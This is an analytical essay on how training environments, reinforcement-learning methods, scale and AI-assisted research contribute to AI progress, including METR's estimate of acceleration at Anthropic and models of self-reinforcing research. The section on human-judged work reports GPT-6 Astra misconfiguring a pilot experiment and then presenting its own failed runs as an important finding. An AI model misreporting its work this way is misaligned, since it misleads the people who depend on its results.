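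In a smaller experiment that did update the weights, Huang and colleagues used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on household chores and online shopping. Training in adapted environments instead of the original ones raised success on familiar kinds of chores from 81.4% to 87.9%, but lowered it slightly on unfamiliar kinds, from 89.6% to 88.8%. Success at shopping rose from 66.0% to 67.4%. These results modestly support adapted training but don't show better transfer to new kinds of task.

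Adaptation might help more by correcting task difficulty. Of 100 household chores, only 6 originally had a pass rate between 40% and 60%, because the agent nearly always solved or nearly always failed most of the others. After adaptation, 80 were in that range, where a pass-or-fail score is most informative. A developer using GRPO could adapt tasks that would otherwise be wasted.

EnvHarness can run out of ways to make tasks harder, even in environments that suit it. By the third round on software repairs, the agent was solving about a third of the training tasks on every attempt, and the second model's changes to them either had no effect or made them impossible. The method also needs environments that can be reset, so it can't help an agent learn from actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email or completing a purchase.

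### Why gains shrink in larger runs

A method can learn faster without being able to reach a higher score, and a short experiment ends before the slower method catches up. SDPO's early lead over GRPO illustrates this common problem. Khatri and colleagues similarly found that longer attempts slowed reinforcement learning at first but raised the highest score it could reach.

A small model may also gain from learning something that a large one already does well. When Adhinarta and colleagues repeated OPSD in long-thinking mode and took the best variant for each model, they found these gains on the maths contests:

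| Model size | Gain |
|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 7.4 points |
| 4 billion | 0.8 points |
| 8 billion | 2.2 points |
| 14 billion | 1.1 points |

An experiment with only the smallest model would have greatly overstated the method's value.

A method's multiplier also depends on what it is compared with. In Zhao and colleagues' run with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, more than half of GRPO's batches soon had no variation in reward, so the model learned nothing from them. OPSD avoids this waste, but a company can also avoid it by removing tasks its model always passes or always fails. Suppose such filtering makes GRPO twice as efficient. A new method with a multiplier of 4 over unfiltered GRPO would then have a multiplier of only 2 for that company, unless the filtering helped the new method too.

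Luck adds to the problem because researchers pursue the ideas that look best. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 ideas that have no effect, and chance moves each score by about two points. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to raise the score by 3.7 points, a gain that will usually vanish in a larger run.

Some gains grow with scale, as the Transformer's did, and Hübotter and colleagues expected SDPO's to do so too. A larger model is better at recognising its own mistakes from an error message, so it should be a better teacher. SDPO did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but its lead over GRPO widened with larger Qwen3 models. However, they measured that lead on coding problems the models had practised. On new problems, SDPO finished 6.2 points behind GRPO with 8 billion parameters and 5.4 points behind with 14 billion. That small improvement is little evidence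 that SDPO would soon overtake GRPO.

### The view that compute and broad data matter more

Many people at AI companies expect new training ideas to matter less than scale. In Patel's summary, they believe more training can "steamroll" problems such as inefficient learning. They point to the history of language research, where specialists worked for years on separate problems, such as translation and grammar, before large general models overtook most of their methods. Amodei's hypothesis that clever techniques matter very little is a version of this view.

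Experiments on self-distillation give this view some support. SDPO extracts much more information from each attempt than GRPO, which uses only a single score per attempt, yet models trained with GRPO did better on new problems and forgot less. Cursor used self-distillation for Composer 2.5, but it also trained the model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version and is training a larger successor with ten times as much compute.

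The argument for scaling is strongest against ideas that only save compute, because a company can buy more chips instead and may prefer a simple method that it knows will work at scale. More chips can't produce more evidence about how one laboratory prepares its slides, or more weeks of experience at one firm. Scale helps with that kind of work only if broad training makes models good enough at learning in context or at building useful simulators. Otherwise, companies will need a way to update a model from a small amount of experience without damaging what it already knows, and SDPO's losses over four fields show how hard that is.

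## What frontier models since 2025 show, and whether they can find the missing ideas

The best AI models of late 2026 can prove famous conjectures in mathematics, but they still can't do ordinary research work to the standard expected of an employee. This fits Patel's view that models learn fastest where work is easy to check and repeat. We can't tell from this how much of their progress came from training environments, because AI companies changed many other things at the same time. AI systems now also do part of the research, so companies may be able to train models on checkable research tasks and have them look for the missing training ideas.

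### Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, much as Ho and colleagues did to estimate software progress. According to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, compared with 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About a week later, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Epoch AI had reported in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the score should have risen by a little over two points in the two months between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, but it rose by five. One release is weak evidence of a faster trend. Epoch AI had also scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September, so scores from different months aren't strictly comparable.

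The index consists mainly of work that a program can score and a model can retry. The test problems are new, but companies can build environments for the same kinds of problem. Both sides therefore expect the index to rise.

*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 for software engineering, despite an overall score two points below Astra's. If the separate scales are comparable, Astra's six-point gap between fields is about five months of progress at the usual rate. The gap persisted in the next version. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology, and found that GPT-6.2 Astra was the best overall but bad at software engineering.

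Such gaps suggest that practice in one field does not fully carry over to the others. But five months is a small gap, and a model that was only a collection of separately trained skills would probably have much larger gaps.

### Proofs of open problems

On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. In October, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. That proof was also in Lean a day after the models found it, according to OpenAI's *Working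 with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

OpenAI also posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that month, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

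Mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well because Lean can check a finished proof and a model can retry the same statement as often as needed. This also helps after training. A company can run thousands of attempts at one theorem and keep the one that Lean accepts, but it has no comparable way to check answers to a question like how to win an election.

The proofs do go beyond the training in one important way, because nobody had a solution to these problems for a model to practise on. In experiments with small models, training on short programming puzzles did little to help them solve difficult problems in general, but frontier models have progressed from exam questions to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. The proofs also greatly weaken the objection that reinforcement learning only selects among approaches a model already has. Even if that is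 true, selecting and combining known steps can evidently produce a proof that no person had found.

But proving a theorem is the same kind of work the models practised in training. The results support the companies' hope that models can generalise to much harder problems, but don't show whether they can generalise to work that has no checker. People also contributed to some of the results. Alpöge, for example, guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until near the end.

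### Work that people have to judge

Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. An employee who handed in such work would have to revise it. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, met Epoch's standard for employees.

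One of the failures involved the kind of judgement that AI research requires. Asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite receiving many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

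A developer can replay these tasks fairly easily by restoring the files and starting again. Checking the results is harder, because a program can confirm that an experiment ran but can't easily determine whether the experiment answers the question. This suggests that companies will also need good graders before they can use replayable environments to train models for such work.

Models are still improving at this kind of work. When Epoch AI's Anson Ho tried to automate his job in February, the AI failed every task. By October, Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch AI now partly automates that task.

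Progress has been faster on freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that when the Remote Labor Index was released, the best agent matched or beat a paid professional on 2.5% of projects, and that Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. Part of this gain may have come from the software around the model, which the Center for AI Safety improved for the later tests. Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, so most attempts still fail.

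Even good work on one part of a job may not add much to what the job produces. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan described their study in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

A simple economic model helps to interpret these figures. METR (2026) used it to estimate how much coding agents help Anthropic's researchers. If people spend a share β of their time on coding, and AI multiplies their code output by M, the model predicts:

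increase in total output = M^β

If coding takes up half of the time, eight times as much code raises total output by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. In Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study, coding activity rose by a factor of up to 2.8. If coding were half of the work, releases should have risen by up to 67%. For a rise of 30%, coding would have to be only about a quarter of the work.

The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, reviewing it and finding out whether anyone wants it. A company can check a program in seconds, but it may need months to learn whether customers will use it, and it can't release the same product to the same market twice. The study shows that a large gain in the checkable part of a job can produce a much smaller gain overall. It measured people working with AI tools, so it doesn't show that models would be bad at the other tasks.

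### Why public results cannot isolate environments

A company could measure how much environments contribute by training the same pretrained model twice, once with all its environments and once with half of them. Nobody has published such an experiment for a frontier model, so outsiders can only compare finished models, which differ in many other ways.

Epoch AI ran into this problem when it looked for acceleration in four measures of capability. Two separate trends best described three of the measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. But reasoning models arrived within a few months of two other changes, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer, so we can't tell from the data which change caused the faster trend. The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and showed no acceleration.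 The faster progress may have been narrower than it seemed, but one benchmark isn't enough to establish that.

The gains in newer models are no easier to attribute to a single cause. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, describes the model as "lightly looped", which probably means that it passes text through some of its layers more than once. If so, the network's design changed as well. Budgets have grown too. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026), the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an 8-fold annual rate in 2026. Extra revenue pays for more compute, which companies can divide among pretraining, environments and experiments.

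Benchmark scores therefore can't prove whether the gains of 2026 came from a better network or more pretraining, as a critic of environment scaling could argue, or from more varied practice, as a supporter could.

### Greenblatt's argument about the trend

In 2025, some people expected capabilities to jump suddenly once companies had good training environments. They thought companies had greatly increased reinforcement learning compute but had used it on poor tasks, so the real scale-up was still to come.

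Ryan Greenblatt argued against this in a September 2025 post for Redwood Research. He expected better environments to matter a good deal, but thought the existing trend already reflected them. Companies had been improving their environments in late 2024 and 2025, and he believed this accounted for a substantial part of the progress in that period. Further improvements would therefore keep progress going at about the same rate, and without them it would slow.

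He reasoned the same way about new training ideas. Companies always need promising ones just to keep up the usual pace, so a lack of them would be a reason to expect a slowdown.

One reply is that companies had only just begun to take environment quality seriously. Greenblatt answered that the people and money for better environments would come from other projects that were probably almost as useful, so moving them would add little. He conceded that a jump was possible if good environments were a much better use of resources than everything else, but he saw little public evidence for that.

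Another reply is that AI will soon be able to build good environments for itself, which would produce better AI and then better environments. Greenblatt agreed that this loop could accelerate progress, but he expected it to start gradually, with models first helping people build mediocre environments. He guessed that to build good ones mostly on their own, models would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours, which was perhaps three years away. A year later, coding agents could clone a website for a few dollars, but the automatic graders for those clones were wrong about a quarter of the time.

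Greenblatt's argument is hard to test because steady progress would fit it whether environments contributed a lot or very little. A sudden acceleration caused by better environments would count against it. Progress did accelerate at Anthropic, but the best available evidence points mainly to another cause.

### How much Anthropic's progress has accelerated

The evaluation organisation METR examined Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. Its staff reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

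The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table combines figures from *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
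| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, it now makes an extra year of progress each year. On the simplest reading, AI's help accounts for 0.8 of that extra year, so without that help progress would still be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

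The estimate has several weaknesses. AECI measures work with clear answers, and training that fits the benchmarks too closely could inflate the scores. Anthropic's earlier progress was also fairly slow, which makes the later pace look more impressive. The company's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed, and METR had no decisive evidence on this. The result also depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with no change in pace before or after it.

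Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because it could help other companies move faster. The material METR saw included figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, so Anthropic may already have much of the information needed to separate the effects of environments from those of other changes.

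Anthropic is more cautious about what has already happened. Its safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the speed of overall progress, which the company can meet by either observing or expecting that speedup. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought the report showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, but because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models.

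Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If METR is right, his general expectation of steady progress was wrong for Anthropic, but his narrower claim about environments could still be correct. If AI's help explains 80% of the acceleration, better environments and everything else together explain only 20%. However, AI's help may include building and checking environments, so the loop that Greenblatt expected to have little effect on overall progress could be part of the explanation. The public version of METR's report isn't enough to determine whether it is.

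### Training models to do AI research

According to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the companies plan to automate AI research first and leave the problem of inefficient learning to the automated researchers. This plan combines the two routes, because practice in environments would produce good researchers, who would then find the ideas that environments alone can't supply.

Some AI research is well suited to this. A model can change a training recipe, run it on a small network and measure whether the loss falls. It can repeat the experiment from the same starting point and get the result within hours. Writing faster code for AI chips is similarly easy to score. Choosing a promising question is harder to score. So is predicting whether a result from a small network will hold in a $100 million run, because a company can't make hundreds of attempts at that size.

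Companies can also justify very inefficient training for this job, because they could use a better researcher in every project they run. So the amount of data models need is a weaker objection here than for a job specific to one laboratory.

In December 2025, Patel objected that automated researchers would lack the ability they are supposed to invent. He later treated this as an open question, and criticised both those who dismiss the possibility that AI could speed up AI progress and those who assume that automated research would quickly produce something godlike.

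METR's evidence is a good reply to the first group. The models that help Anthropic's researchers learned from vastly more data than any person sees, yet they seem to have sped up the research a lot. There are signs of this at OpenAI too. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a study of people who work on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of working days on which they completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year. A model doesn't necessarily need a better way to learn in order to invent one, just as the engineers who designed the first calculators didn't need to be fast at arithmetic.

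Patel's objection still holds in a narrower form, because AI can speed up researchers without replacing them. METR found that AI systems had not yet independently carried out major, high-impact training tasks. People were probably still choosing most of the questions and judging most of the answers. AECI measures how well models perform, but not how much data they needed. Anthropic could have doubled its pace by finding many small compute multipliers, without getting any closer to a model that learns a job as quickly as a person.

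The mathematical proofs are some reason to think models could go further, since they required new ideas, or at least new combinations of old ones. GPT-6 Astra's failed pilot experiment is evidence against this. Lean can reject a mathematician's bad proof, but a researcher who mistakes the result of a faulty set-up for a discovery may get no error message. SDPO's fourfold saving on coding problems disappeared on new problems, which shows how such a mistake happens. An environment for AI research would have to check for such mistakes, or it would train models to find ideas that look good only in the original experiment.

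### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that effective compute grows through both training compute and compute multipliers, and AI's help speeds up only the search for multipliers. The multipliers therefore have to grow more than twice as fast to double overall progress.

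Let f be the overall acceleration, and let g_C and g_S be the normal growth rates of compute and software on a logarithmic scale. If x is the required acceleration in software, then:

f × (g_C + g_S) = g_C + x × g_S

x = f + (f − 1) × g_C / g_S

If compute and software each grow about fourfold a year, software would have to improve three times as fast as it does now to double overall progress. If software instead improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, it would have to improve about 2.6 times as fast. Cotra estimates a range of 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.

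Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that software progress is proportional to the square root of each. Making software progress two to three times as fast without more experiment compute would then take four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each further idea takes more work, so Cotra estimates that about ten times as much labour would be needed, though she calls this very uncertain. She means that each researcher would need to do ten days' work in a day, because hiring ten times as many people would achieve less.

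Anthropic employees have given similar figures, of up to 12 times, in informal polls. METR gave these little weight because the employees hadn't thought about their answers for long. Its own July estimate of 2.83 was much lower, although it covered only AI's help with code. Even if researchers had spent all their time coding, eight times as much code would have increased their output only eightfold. Cotra's figure can be right only if AI became much more useful between July and October, or if it also helps a great deal with other parts of the work.

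METR's lower estimate of the acceleration fits the July figure better. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, the same formula gives a software acceleration of 1.65 to 1.8, which requires about three times as much labour before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A threefold gain in researchers' output is therefore compatible with a modest acceleration, though this doesn't show that 1.4 is right.

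### The compute bottleneck

Extra labour helps less if researchers can't test their ideas. Suppose a company has enough experiment compute for 100 medium-sized training runs a month. If AI raises the number of good proposals from 200 to 2,000, the company can still test only 100. It can choose the best 5% instead of the best half, but the gain is much less than tenfold. Under Cotra's assumption, ten times as much labour makes software progress only 3.2 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it 10 times as fast.

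Large runs are necessary because small ones can mislead. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Conversely, training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have seemed a waste of time, but the same idea became very valuable with larger models. An automated researcher that could only experiment on small models might have rejected it.

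Training compute is another bottleneck, even if researchers need no more experiments. Some of the largest past gains, such as the Transformer's, grew with the size of the training run. If most software progress comes from gains like these, a company that stops building larger clusters will lose much of that progress, however many researchers it has.

Researchers might get round this by finding one idea that saves a great deal of compute at any scale, or many small ones. Epoch AI's Anson Ho suspects that both are difficult, because otherwise people would have found such ideas already. Ho also suggests that better environments might be enough, since gains from better data may depend less on the size of the training run. Automated researchers could then make rapid progress by building environments instead of inventing algorithms. But they would meet diminishing returns, as He et al. did when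 they added environments for small models.

Coordination could also limit progress. In a July 2026 report summarised on Epoch AI's page on software progress, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results may hold back millions of automated researchers.

Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The finding matters because METR's staff saw internal data on how Anthropic uses its compute. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong the finding is.

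### When progress would feed on itself

Better AI can do more research, which produces better AI. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research effort. Epoch AI describes the usual model, in which doubling the total research effort to date multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

Now suppose AI does all of the research, and the amount it does each month rises in proportion to the efficiency of the software. Doubling the total effort again takes twice as much work as the last doubling did, but the work goes 2^r times as fast. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of:

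2 / 2^r = 2^(1 − r)

The table shows how long successive doublings would take if the first took 12 months:

| Returns (r) | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the researchers improve, so progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time. In the model, an r of 1.5 produces infinitely many doublings in about three and a half years, so something the model leaves out would have to stop the process.

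A fixed supply of experiment compute raises the value of r needed for progress to be self-reinforcing. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, and only labour grows, research speeds up with the square root of software efficiency, so r must exceed 2. Better software might also reduce the compute each experiment needs, which would bring the threshold back down towards 1.

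Published estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1, and they may contain two errors with opposite effects. Ho points out that they assume software progress of about threefold a year. If the true figure is tenfold, r should be much higher, about double in the simplest version of the model. But the estimates also attribute all the gains to research effort, though some came from larger training runs. If half of the measured progress came from scale, r would fall by half, and the two corrections would roughly cancel.

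Ho concluded in February 2026 that a self-accelerating process was less likely than he had thought, though still possible. He put the probability of extreme outcomes, such as a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year, at about 15%. METR's later finding is a reason to raise that estimate somewhat, because it shows that AI can already speed up progress without faster growth in training compute. However, it doesn't measure r. The rate of progress could double once as AI takes over the easier parts of research, then stay at that level. Progress would have to keep speeding up after AI had taken over most of the work, with little or no growth in compute, to show that r is above the threshold.
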